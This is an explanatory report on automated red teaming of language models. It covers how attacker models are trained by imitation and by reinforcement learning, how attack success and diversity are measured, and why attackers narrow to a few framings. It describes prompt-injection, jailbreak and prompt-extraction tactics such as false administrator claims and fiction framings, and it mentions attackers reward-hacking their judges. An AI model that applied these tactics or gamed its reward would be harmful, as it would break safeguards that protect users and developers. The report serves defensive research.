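# Imitation learning and reinforcement learning in automated red teaming of language models

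## What is automated red teaming, and how is an attacker model trained?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before malicious attackers do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines AI red teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. This report covers the red teaming of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their typical faults are giving dangerous advice, leaking confidential text, and obeying instructions that a third party has planted in a web page.

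People first did red teaming by hand and still do much of it that way, but human testing gets more expensive as models get safer. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a team at OpenAI recruited 127 remote workers to break a small model, GPT-5-Mini, on short tasks such as guarding a password. On top of base pay, the team offered a bounty, usually $510, for each pairing of a system and a type of task. The workers averaged about 33 attempts per task and succeeded on 36% of tasks. Against a version that the team had trained to resist attacks, they averaged 52 attempts and succeeded on 12%.

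Hand-written attacks also become less useful as a model trains on them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI project, points out that a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks quickly overfits. It learns to resist the patterns in the collection but remains vulnerable to an adversary who changes approach.

Automated red teaming uses a second language model to write attacks, an idea that Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. The model can generate thousands of attacks and tailor them to the weaknesses of the system under test. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) stress the advantage of this tailoring in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, but they still see automated red teaming as a complement to human testers. Wallace's team is similarly cautious. Its attacker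 outperformed people on the same set of scenarios, but humans may think of situations or kinds of attack that the model misses.

### One test goal from start to finish

The automated red teaming loop has three roles. The *attacker* is a model that writes inputs meant to make the model under test, the *target*, fail. The *judge* determines whether an attack succeeded, and it can be a short program, a trained classifier or another language model.

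One harmless example of an attacker's goal is to make a company's chatbot reveal a four-digit PIN. The chatbot's system prompt (the instructions that the developer places before every conversation) contains the PIN and an order never to reveal it. Guo and colleagues include a task of this kind. Each of their tasks has a message with high authority, an empty slot for a message with low authority, and a few lines of Python that grade the reply.

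The attacker receives the goal and fills the slot with a plain request for the PIN. The target refuses. The judge searches the reply for the four digits, finds none and returns 0. The attacker receives the score and tries a different approach, perhaps a false claim to be an administrator. If the target now gives the PIN, the judge finds the digits and returns 1, and the tester has a recorded failure that someone can study, repair and test again.

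Some attackers write a single message without seeing any of the target's responses. Others get a limited number of tries and read each result before the next, which seems to help a lot. Wallace and colleagues found that, for the same number of queries, an attacker that could read its earlier results succeeded more often than one making independent tries.

The PIN test is a toy example, but current models fail tests like it. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and used an AI agent, steered by a human researcher, to try to extract it. They got the code from 296 models. Each leak shows that the model followed a user's request over its instructions at least once, but not how often it would leak again.

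That distinction matters for the *attack success rate*, the number most papers report. The rate can mean the share of individual attacks that succeed, or the share of test goals achieved within a stated number of attempts. The two can differ widely. In the human test of GPT-5-Mini described above, the workers succeeded on 36% of tasks but with about 1.5% of attempts.

A judge for the PIN task is easy to write, but an attacker that knows the PIN could exploit it by typing the digits itself and getting the target to repeat them. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues prevent this by removing the PIN from everything their agent reads. Most goals are harder to check. No simple program can decide whether a reply contains usable dangerous advice, for example, so researchers have a language model score the reply against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Padmakumar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, start from a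 goal in plain words and have a large model write the rubric as well. Their scheme gives a low reward for output too badly formed to contain an attack, a slightly higher reward for a proper attack that fails, and a high reward for one that succeeds.

Every such judge makes mistakes, and a model in training tends to find them. This leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model earns reward through a shortcut without solving the real problem. In red teaming, for example, the attacker can paste the forbidden content into the attack and ask the target only to translate it. The judge detects harmful text in the reply, even though the target has supplied nothing new. Wallace and colleagues filter out such attacks and give any invalid attack a reward of 0.

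### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often confuse jailbreaking and prompt injection, two common terms for attacks, so the software developer Simon Willison (2024) published a post to insist that they are different.

The NIST glossary defines a *jailbreak* as an attack by the model's own user, meant to get around restrictions on what the model may produce, such as its refusal to help with a crime. A *prompt injection* exploits the way applications combine trusted instructions and untrusted text into one input. The user types the hostile text in a direct injection, while in an indirect one a third party plants it in a web page, email or document that the model will read later, and the user is often the victim.

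The PIN attack is a direct prompt injection. Because it targets text the developer meant to hide, it is also what NIST calls prompt extraction. Definitions vary, however. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, while Wallace and colleagues treat the two as separate classes. For training an attacker, they differ mostly in how success is judged. A program can often verify an injection, in this case by checking whether the PIN's digits appear in the output, whereas a jailbreak usually needs a person or a model to assess harm.

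### Learning from examples

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole message is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a *policy*, usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. So $\pi_\theta(a \mid g)$ is the probability that the attacker writes attack $a$ when given goal $g$.

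Every method of training an attacker changes $\theta$ so that some messages become more likely and others less likely. The methods differ in where the messages come from and in what determines which ones to favour.

*Imitation learning* takes them from a collection of examples. Its usual form for language models is *supervised fine-tuning*: somebody takes an existing model and trains it further on pairs of a goal and an attack. If $D$ is the collection, the objective is

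$$\max_\theta \sum_{(g,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid g).$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the example attacks as probable as possible. The logarithm turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum, with one term per token. It also penalizes the model most for the tokens it predicts worst. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 contributes about −0.7, while one at 0.01 contributes about −4.6, so raising the second probability can increase the sum far more.

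This formula includes neither the target nor the judge, so an attack that worked two years ago against a model since withdrawn counts as much as one that works today, unless someone filtered it out of $D$.

### Learning from a reward

*Reinforcement learning* drops the fixed collection. The attacker writes its own attacks, the target answers, the judge scores the answer, and training makes the attacker more likely to write what scored well. With $r(g,a)$ for the judge's score, the objective is

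$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{g,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid g)}\big[r(g,a)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over attacks that the attacker writes. When the judge returns only 0 or 1, as it does for the PIN, the expected reward is the probability that a new attack succeeds. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker on this kind of reward. They reversed their Python graders so that the attacker received a reward of 1 whenever the target broke its instructions, and trained it against the hardened version of GPT-5-Mini, whose weights were frozen. The attacker started as a version of GPT-5 that had been fine-tuned to remove its safety guardrails. Its success rate was low at first and rose during training.

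The second term is a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from which training began. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid g)}\right].$$

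Suppose the attacker has become a hundred times as likely as the reference model to write a certain message. That message contributes log 100, about 4.6, to the average. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. At $\beta = 0.1$, the message incurs a penalty of 0.46, while the maximum reward is 1. Without a penalty, the attacker can drift into odd text that a flawed judge happens to score highly, or put nearly all its probability on one message that works.

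If the attacker had an *imitation stage* first (supervised training on example attacks), the reference model is usually the model that stage produced, so the penalty keeps the attacker close to the examples. Without an imitation stage, the penalty keeps it close to an ordinary chatbot.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

The attacker's developers often cannot see inside the target, and the judge may be a few lines of Python, so they cannot directly calculate which change of wording would have raised an attack's score. Instead, they sample attacks, score them and make the attacker more likely to produce the better ones. A score of 0.4 is excellent against a target that resists most attacks but poor against a weak one, so which attacks count as better depends on the target.

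An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which needs less compute because it replaces that network's prediction with the average score of several outputs sampled for the same question. Many recent attackers are trained with GRPO, including those built by Padmakumar's team and by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft. The Microsoft paper, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), cites three other projects that applied GRPO to prompt injection and three that applied it to jailbreaks.

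For the PIN, one round might go like this. The attacker writes eight separate attacks on the same goal. The target answers each one and the judge scores the answers. Two succeed and six fail, so the average is 0.25. Each attack then receives an *advantage*, its distance from the average in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

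Here the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. In the basic version, every token of an attack is assigned the advantage of the whole message. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attacks and lowers that of the tokens in the failed ones, while the KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model. If only one of the eight attacks had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

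Once its weights have changed, the attacker differs slightly from the model that wrote the eight attacks. GRPO therefore also tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability at the time of sampling, and gives no further credit for pushing that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. This limit is easily confused with the KL penalty, which compares the attacker with a different model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the model that sampled the group lags slightly behind the current one, whereas the reference model used for the KL penalty stays frozen.

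Now suppose the target refuses all eight attacks. Every score is 0, so the average and standard deviation are also 0, and the formula is undefined. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in this case, so the group contributes nothing to the reward signal. The same happens when all eight attacks succeed, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group. An attacker that always fails therefore gets no reward signal to learn from.

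### What each kind of training leaves out

Examples show an attacker model which attacks have worked. They can include whole *attack families* (groups of attacks that rely on the same idea) that the attacker would probably not have produced without them. But these attacks worked in the past, often against other targets.

A reward measures whether an attack works against the target as it is now. When Wallace and colleagues trained attacker and target together (the target is then called the *defender*), the attacker would find a strategy, the defender would learn to resist it, and the attacker would move on to another. A fixed set of examples can't adapt to such changes. But the attacker only receives rewards for attacks it actually writes. If it never tries a false claim of authority, it can't learn from the reward that one would have got the PIN.

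OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) described the automated attackers of its day as often repeating known strategies or else producing novel attacks that did not work. These failures fit the gaps in learning from examples and from rewards. The question is how far examples and rewards can make up for each other's gaps, and when a reward alone is enough.

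## How do you measure whether an attacker finds many kinds of failure?

The attack success rate alone is a poor basis for comparing attackers, because an attacker that repeats one trick can score higher than one that finds ten different weaknesses.

### Success within k attempts

Researchers report the success rate either per attempt or per goal within $k$ attempts, which they often write as ASR@k. If every attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

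$$P(\text{success within } k) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. It has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 400, although the attack itself is no better.

Success rate per attempt and success rate within ten attempts can rank attackers in opposite orders. Suppose attacker A always achieves the same four of ten goals and never the other six, while attacker B has a 20% chance of achieving any goal on each attempt. Per attempt, A scores 40% and B scores 20%. Within ten attempts, A still scores 40%, but B scores $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%.

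Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled 49 replies from Llama 2, a 2023 model, to each of 100 harmful requests. Raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, left the success rate per attempt at around 20% except at the highest settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose, because more requests now had a small chance of working.

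Published comparisons sometimes mix success within many attempts with success on a single attempt. Chouldechova's team discuss one in which a jailbreak scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first was scored on the best of 392 replies per goal and the second on one reply. They also sent Llama 2 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% with about as many attempts, though under a different judge. Any claim about success within $k$ attempts therefore needs a baseline of plain requests repeated $k$ times.

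Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes would report success on about 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even if no attack had worked.

Even an accurate ASR@k doesn't show whether an attacker repeats itself. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave attackers ten attempts per goal against GPT-4 Turbo. When the team counted the best attempt for each goal, an attacker trained only to succeed and one also rewarded for varying its attacks both reached 100%, although the first wrote nearly the same attack every time.

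### Measures of diversity

Comparing wording takes the least compute of any way to detect repetition. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with reference translations. *Self-BLEU* compares each attack with the attacker's other attacks and averages the results, so a high score means a lot of repetition. Many papers report 1 − Self-BLEU as diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) averages over runs of two to five words, while *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses single words, so their scores are not comparable. Self-BLEU also measures only wording, so it scores two false claims of authority as completely different if they have no words in common.

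*Embedding distance* tries to compare meaning. An embedding model converts each attack $i$ into a vector $e_i$, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. For $n$ attacks, the mean distance over all pairs is

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

In Beutel's jailbreak experiments, the attacker trained only to succeed did so 96% of the time but had a diversity of 0.02. An untrained model that saw one example in its prompt had a diversity of 0.24, but only 1% of its attacks worked. Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found a much milder trade-off. Their untrained model's successful attacks were only slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers, and the more successful trained attackers also tended to be more diverse.

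An embedding reflects both what an attack asks for and how it asks. If an attacker requests a satirical article about one crime and then about another, the vectors differ even though the trick is the same. Beutel and colleagues remove the part of each vector that reflects the goal. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) replaces the goal with a blank before computing the embedding.

Human readers may still disagree with a diversity score. Beutel's team also tested curiosity-driven training, which rewards novelty. It raised diversity from 0.02 to 0.08, but the attacks looked fairly uniform to the human eye. An attacker can also increase its distance score by adding arbitrary text, so the team penalized long attacks.

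A third approach is to label each successful attack with its family and look at how the successes are distributed. If a share $p_j$ of them belongs to family $j$, the *Shannon entropy* is

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j,$$

where a family with no successes contributes nothing. The exponential, $e^H$, is the *effective number of families*: the number of equally common families that would give the same entropy.

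As an example, three attackers each make 100 attempts. Attacker 1 succeeds 90 times, always with the same family. Attacker 2 succeeds 50 times, ten times in each of five families. Attacker 3 also succeeds 50 times across five families, but 46 of those successes are in one family and the other four families have one each.

| | Success rate | Families found | Entropy | Effective number of families |
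|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker 2 | 50% | 5 | 1.61 | 5 |
| Attacker 3 | 50% | 5 | 0.39 | 1.5 |

Suppose the developer fixes the weakness behind Attacker 1's only family, and that family is also one of Attacker 2's five. Attacker 1 then has no successes left, while Attacker 2 still has 40. Attackers 2 and 3 have the same number of families but different effective numbers.

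In *ASPIRE*, a Google project, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) divide the entropy by its maximum, $\ln K$ for a list of $K$ families, to get a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on the list, so Attacker 2 scores 1 on a list of its own five families but 0.46 on a list of 34. They also report the Gini-Simpson index, $1-\sum_j p_j^2$, which is the probability that two successes drawn at random come from different families. It is 0 for Attacker 1, 0.8 for Attacker 2 and about 0.15 for Attacker 3. Rare families affect it less than they affect entropy.

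### From diversity to coverage

Diversity describes the attacks an attacker found, while coverage is the share of all the target's weaknesses, known or unknown, that it found. Hong and colleagues point out that a few very dissimilar attacks can score as diverse without covering the range of attacks that work. In the example above, if the target is vulnerable to 40 families of attack, Attacker 2 missed 35 of them, even though its successes were spread evenly across the five it found.

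A higher success rate can also come with lower coverage. He and colleagues tested each half of their system alone, counting each distinct combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and a place to plant the injection as one vulnerability. The exploiting half, which works on promising attacks, succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 vulnerabilities, while the exploring half, which looks for new attacks, succeeded in 40.0% and found 81.

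Nobody has a full list of a model's weaknesses, so researchers measure coverage against a list of known techniques. Damianakis and Psounis use their own catalogue of 34 prompt injection techniques and count a technique as covered if it works at least once. Their attacker, AutoPI, needs no training. It prompts a language model to write an injection for each technique and then reworks the ones that fail. They compared it with Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, on 949 tests of an agent running the open model Qwen3.6-35B. With equal compute, the trained attacker succeeded on 84.1% of the tests and AutoPI on 42.9%. In a longer run, however, the trained attacker's successes covered 21 techniques and AutoPI's covered 31. More than 99% of the trained attacker's successes included a claim of authority.

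This comparison favours AutoPI because the same catalogue guides its search and grades the result. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also measured embedding diversity, which doesn't use the catalogue. By this measure, AutoPI led on the tests that a standard template had failed to break. Over all tests, though, PIMiner, an attacker that works from a library of strategies collected in advance, equalled AutoPI under one embedding model and beat it under another. AutoPI's lead therefore depends partly on how diversity is measured.

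Technique counts also tend to favour attackers with more successes. When Damianakis and Psounis sampled 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques and the reinforcement-learning attacker 16.5. Combining techniques also raises the count, because an attack gets credit for every technique it uses. On a small benchmark where no attacker had more than 13 labelled successes, PIMiner combined about five techniques per attack and covered more techniques than AutoPI.

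Pooling the results of several attackers reveals some of what each one missed. Three techniques that never worked for AutoPI worked for one of the other attackers, and six worked only for AutoPI. Together, the attackers got all 34 techniques to work at least once. This gives a minimum for the number of weaknesses in the target, but no maximum.

The Good-Turing method estimates the *missing mass*, which here is the probability that an attacker's next success will belong to a family it hasn't used before. The estimate is the share of successes whose family has appeared exactly once. For Attacker 3 that is 4 out of 50, or 8%, and for Attacker 2 it is 0. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on the missing mass that stays valid when testers check results as they arrive and decide when to stop. Such methods assume that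 past and future cases come from the same distribution. When one attacker supplies all the cases, a missing mass near zero means that this attacker is unlikely to produce a new family, but a different attacker may still find many.

### A fair test of imitation

Suppose researchers want to know what examples add to an attacker's training, so they train one attacker on examples and then on a reward, and a second on the reward alone.

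Both attackers should start from the same base model. Otherwise an improvement attributed to imitation may come from a stronger model, or from one with its safety training removed. Beutel and colleagues removed the guardrails from all their attackers because a guarded model may refuse to write attacks. Both attackers should also get the same prompts. Padmakumar's attackers had no imitation stage, but their prompts suggested ways to disguise each request, and the untrained model succeeded 33.89% of the time on the kinds of goal used in training. Such hints give an attacker some of what it would learn from examples, so they can make an imitation stage look less useful than it is.

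A fair comparison has to account for compute as well as the number of attempts, because some attempts use much more compute than others. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests, an AutoPI attempt took about 0.6 seconds of GPU time and a PIMiner attempt about 14. The reinforcement-learning attacker took 1.8 seconds, or at least 4.7 with its training included. At equal compute, it could make 41 attempts per test, against up to 529 for AutoPI. Leaving out training compute would favour whichever attacker had trained longer.

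A fair comparison between attackers needs a limit on queries to the target as well as on training steps. Supervised training on existing examples doesn't query the target, while reinforcement learning needs a reply to every attack it scores. If researchers match only the number of training steps, an attacker trained only with reinforcement learning gets more chances to learn about the target than one that spends some of those steps on supervised training.

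Collecting the examples also takes effort. People may have written them, or an earlier search may have found them by querying the same target. PIMiner, for instance, built its library on the benchmark and the target that Damianakis and Psounis later used to test it. Leaving out this effort makes imitation look too efficient. But if a collection helps against twenty targets, only part of the effort should be counted for the first one, so imitation's efficiency may depend on how many targets the researchers plan to attack.

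Reinforcement learning results also vary widely from run to run. Beutel's team trained each attacker three times, and the curiosity-driven one had a success rate of 0.69 plus or minus 0.42. With a single run per method, one could rank above another by luck, and reporting only the best run would favour the more erratic method. Diversity can also fall during training, so it matters when it is measured. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore tracks the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate.

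Then there is the judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In one example, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. The same can happen with two attackers. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks translated into rarely used languages on three small models. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successes, while a language model with a rubric counted 2.7%. Of the 50 replies the team read, 31 only translated the request back into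 English.

People should therefore check a sample of successes and failures from each attacker separately. Without those checks, the bias probably favours the reward-only attacker, which may have had longer to learn the judge's mistakes. It also helps to use a different judge for the final test. When Padmakumar and colleagues changed both the judge and the goals, their best attacker's success rate fell from 85% to 29.35%. The untrained model scored 20.87% on the same final test, so most of the apparent gain from training disappeared. Because the judge and goals changed together, we can't tell how much of the fall came from the judge.

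Finally, the test should include attack families that are absent from the examples. Otherwise an attacker that has memorized its examples looks as capable as one that has learned to find weaknesses. For a second benchmark, PIMiner had built its library on 20 of the 41 test scenarios. It broke 16 of the 41 and AutoPI broke 14, but on the 21 scenarios PIMiner had not seen, it broke 9 and AutoPI broke 10. These differences are small, and new scenarios are an easier test than new families, since an old trick may work in a new setting. To test for new families, researchers would label every example, remove some families entirely, and see whether the trained attacker still finds them. The list of families also needs to draw on sources other than the examples, or it will have no category for anything new that the reward-only attacker discovers.

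## Why does reinforcement learning alone start slowly and then repeat itself?

An attacker with no examples to copy has to find its first successful attacks by chance, which can take hundreds of attempts against a well-defended target. Once an attack is scored as a success, training pushes the attacker to write it again, though sometimes the attack has only fooled the judge.

### Too few successes to learn from

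As noted earlier, an attacker learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every attack fails or every attack succeeds. If each attack succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attacks contains at least one success and one failure is

$$P(\text{signal}) = 1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected attempts per success | Groups with a learning signal | Share of those groups with only one success |
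|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | 3% | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 15% | 93% |
| 5% | 20 | 56% | 66% |
| 20% | 5 | 97% | 12% |

At a 0.2% success rate, the attacker has to write about 32 groups, or 500 attacks, to get one group it can learn from. At 5%, it can learn from more than half of its groups. Raising the success rate from 0.2% to 5% before reinforcement learning begins therefore makes such groups about 18 times as common.

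When only one attack in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.87 (last column), and GRPO applies that number to every token in the message, whether or not the token helped the attack succeed. The effect of the incidental tokens would average out over many successes, but a single success is too few for that. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, argues formally that when successes are few, GRPO estimates the useful part of its update from very few samples, often one, so the update is noisy.

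The formula assumes that all goals are equally hard, but real goals vary in difficulty. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports an experiment with groups of 16 in which about 4% of attacks succeeded early in training. At that rate, the formula predicts a signal in 50% of groups, but only 39% gave one. Late in training, about 40% of attacks succeeded, so almost every group should have given a signal, but only 89% did. Successes clustering on the easy goals would explain both shortfalls. The hardest goals, where the attacker most needs to learn, provide the least signal.

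Strong defences can stop learning almost entirely. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a prompt injection attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned to resist such attacks. With standard GRPO, the average reward stayed near zero. The team attributes this to the attacker overfitting to the few attacks that succeed. The entropy of its token probabilities falls, its attacks become more alike, and it stops exploring before it has found anything that works broadly. A trainer can start with easier problems in mathematics, but in red teaming the difficulty depends on the target, unless the trainer begins with a weakened one.

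Yin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that grows when rewards are low and switches off once entropy exceeds a cap. Without the cap, the bonus would outweigh the rare rewards and turn the attacks into gibberish. They also multiplied the advantage of successful attacks by up to about five when successes were scarce. In standard GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so a single success with an advantage of +3.87 has the same total weight as the 15 failures in its group. The team argues that this is too little, because a success reveals a real weakness while a failed attack gives almost no information about how to succeed. With both changes, the average reward rose steadily against the same target.

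Another approach is to give failed attacks different scores, so that they can still be compared when every attack in a group fails. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. For some targets, a filter may block the attack before it reaches the model. If blocked and refused attacks both scored zero, the attacker would get no credit for learning to pass the filter, so the bank gives an intermediate score to an attack that gets through and receives a reply. Its judge also grades replies on a scale, which separates partial compliance from a flat refusal.

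Partial credit can help even an attacker that starts with almost no successes. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, to attack GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. Before training, it succeeded on none of the goals from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and on 0.5% of those from HarmBench, another such collection. After training, it succeeded on 79% and 71% respectively. The early failures came largely from the attacker, which identified the task as adversarial and censored its own reasoning. The team scored the attacker's text and reasoning as well as the target's reply, and the attacker overcame its self-censorship after about ten training steps. Near-zero success is easier to overcome when the attacker refuses the task than when the target is strong, because scores for the attacker's own text can change its behaviour without any success against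 the target.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, get a signal from failures by comparing them. Their method keeps the best attack so far, $x^*$, and asks another language model which is more likely to work, $x^*$ or the new attack $x$. The probability that this model assigns to the new attack,

$$r^{\text{pref}} = P(x \succ x^*),$$

becomes part of the reward. Two failed attacks rarely get exactly the same probability, so the group's standard deviation is no longer zero. The weight on this comparison changes during training, so that it guides the attacker early on without outweighing real successes later.

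The attacker, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded in 58% of tests against Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark of AI agents doing office and banking tasks. The best fixed template succeeded in 24%. Against GPT-5-nano, the attacker succeeded in 11.5% and the best template in 1.6%. But the attacker could make up to 260 queries per test and adapt to the results, which a template can't do, so these gaps don't show how much the comparisons contributed. Each comparison is also only a model's prediction of what would work. The more the reward depends on these predictions, the more the attacker can gain from attacks that the model rates highly, whether or not they work.

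### How the attacks become alike

Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that their attacker used only a few framings after GRPO training. It almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel, whatever the goal. Chris Tava, also at Microsoft, then tried to reproduce the effect in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, using open models and a criterion fixed in advance.

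The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Before each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. Its prompt named the goal but suggested no strategy. A classifier judged the defender's replies, and the attacker received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with no reward for novelty or style. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained to refuse the attacks that had worked. Tava ran the procedure three times with different random seeds, and each run had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

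To follow the attacker's variety, Tava defined *Attack Diversity Retention* (ADR). After each update the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 requests it had not trained on. Let $d_b(u)$ be the mean embedding distance between its attacks on request $b$ after $u$ updates. Then

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the attacks on a given request are as spread out as the untrained model's, and 0.75 means a quarter of that spread is gone. The measure compares only attacks on the same request, so giving the attacker different requests doesn't by itself raise the score. Tava counted diversity as reduced only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacker had also become more successful. The second condition excludes attackers that repeat themselves because training has broken them.

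| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs met the criterion only at the end. In two of them, diversity rose before it fell, climbing well above its starting value to 1.41 and 1.66, perhaps because the attacker had barely begun to learn and was still exploring. Measurements from only the first few updates of those runs would have suggested that training increases diversity.

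By the end of training, attacks that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical made up 63% of successes, up from 14% in the first three updates, and claims of authority had almost disappeared. In the prompt injection tests described earlier, by contrast, a trained attacker used a claim of authority in more than 99% of its successes. Which trick an attacker comes to rely on seems to depend on the target, the task and the judge.

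The three runs also ended with different mixtures of attack families. In run 1, a single family supplied 79% of successes, while in run 3 four families supplied between 17% and 32% each. Yet both runs lost almost the same amount of spread, because attacks also became more alike within families. Counting families would not have detected this narrowing. In one run, the Gini-Simpson index of the attacks rose from 0.60 to 0.72, which would normally count as an improvement, while the mean distance between attacks of the same family on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

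Some of the decline may come from longer attacks. Attacks roughly doubled in length in two runs, and longer texts tend to lie closer together in embedding space. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final values rose to between 0.68 and 0.72, and their confidence intervals no longer fell entirely below 0.75, though they stayed below 1. Only 13% to 21% of pairs were near-duplicates, so the attacker had not collapsed onto one message. The confidence intervals are probably too optimistic, because Tava decided to stop, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that diversity had fallen below the threshold in all three runs.

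#### The search for a cause

The defender may cause the narrowing, because as it learns to refuse more kinds of attack, fewer remain for the attacker to use. To test this and other explanations, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, ran three versions of the experiment from the same seed. In the first, the attacker and defender trained together as before. In the second, the defender stayed frozen. In the third, both trained, but the attacker learned at half the usual rate.

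| | Trained together | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Share of attacks that succeeded, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Share of attacks that succeeded, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against the frozen defender, the reverse of what this explanation predicts. By iteration 24, its diversity was almost the same against either defender. A changing defender seems to delay the narrowing, presumably because the attacker has to keep adjusting, but doesn't prevent it. The slower attacker kept more variety but was less successful. When Tava compared the versions at similar success rates, between 40% and 60%, the slower attacker's diversity was between that of the other two.

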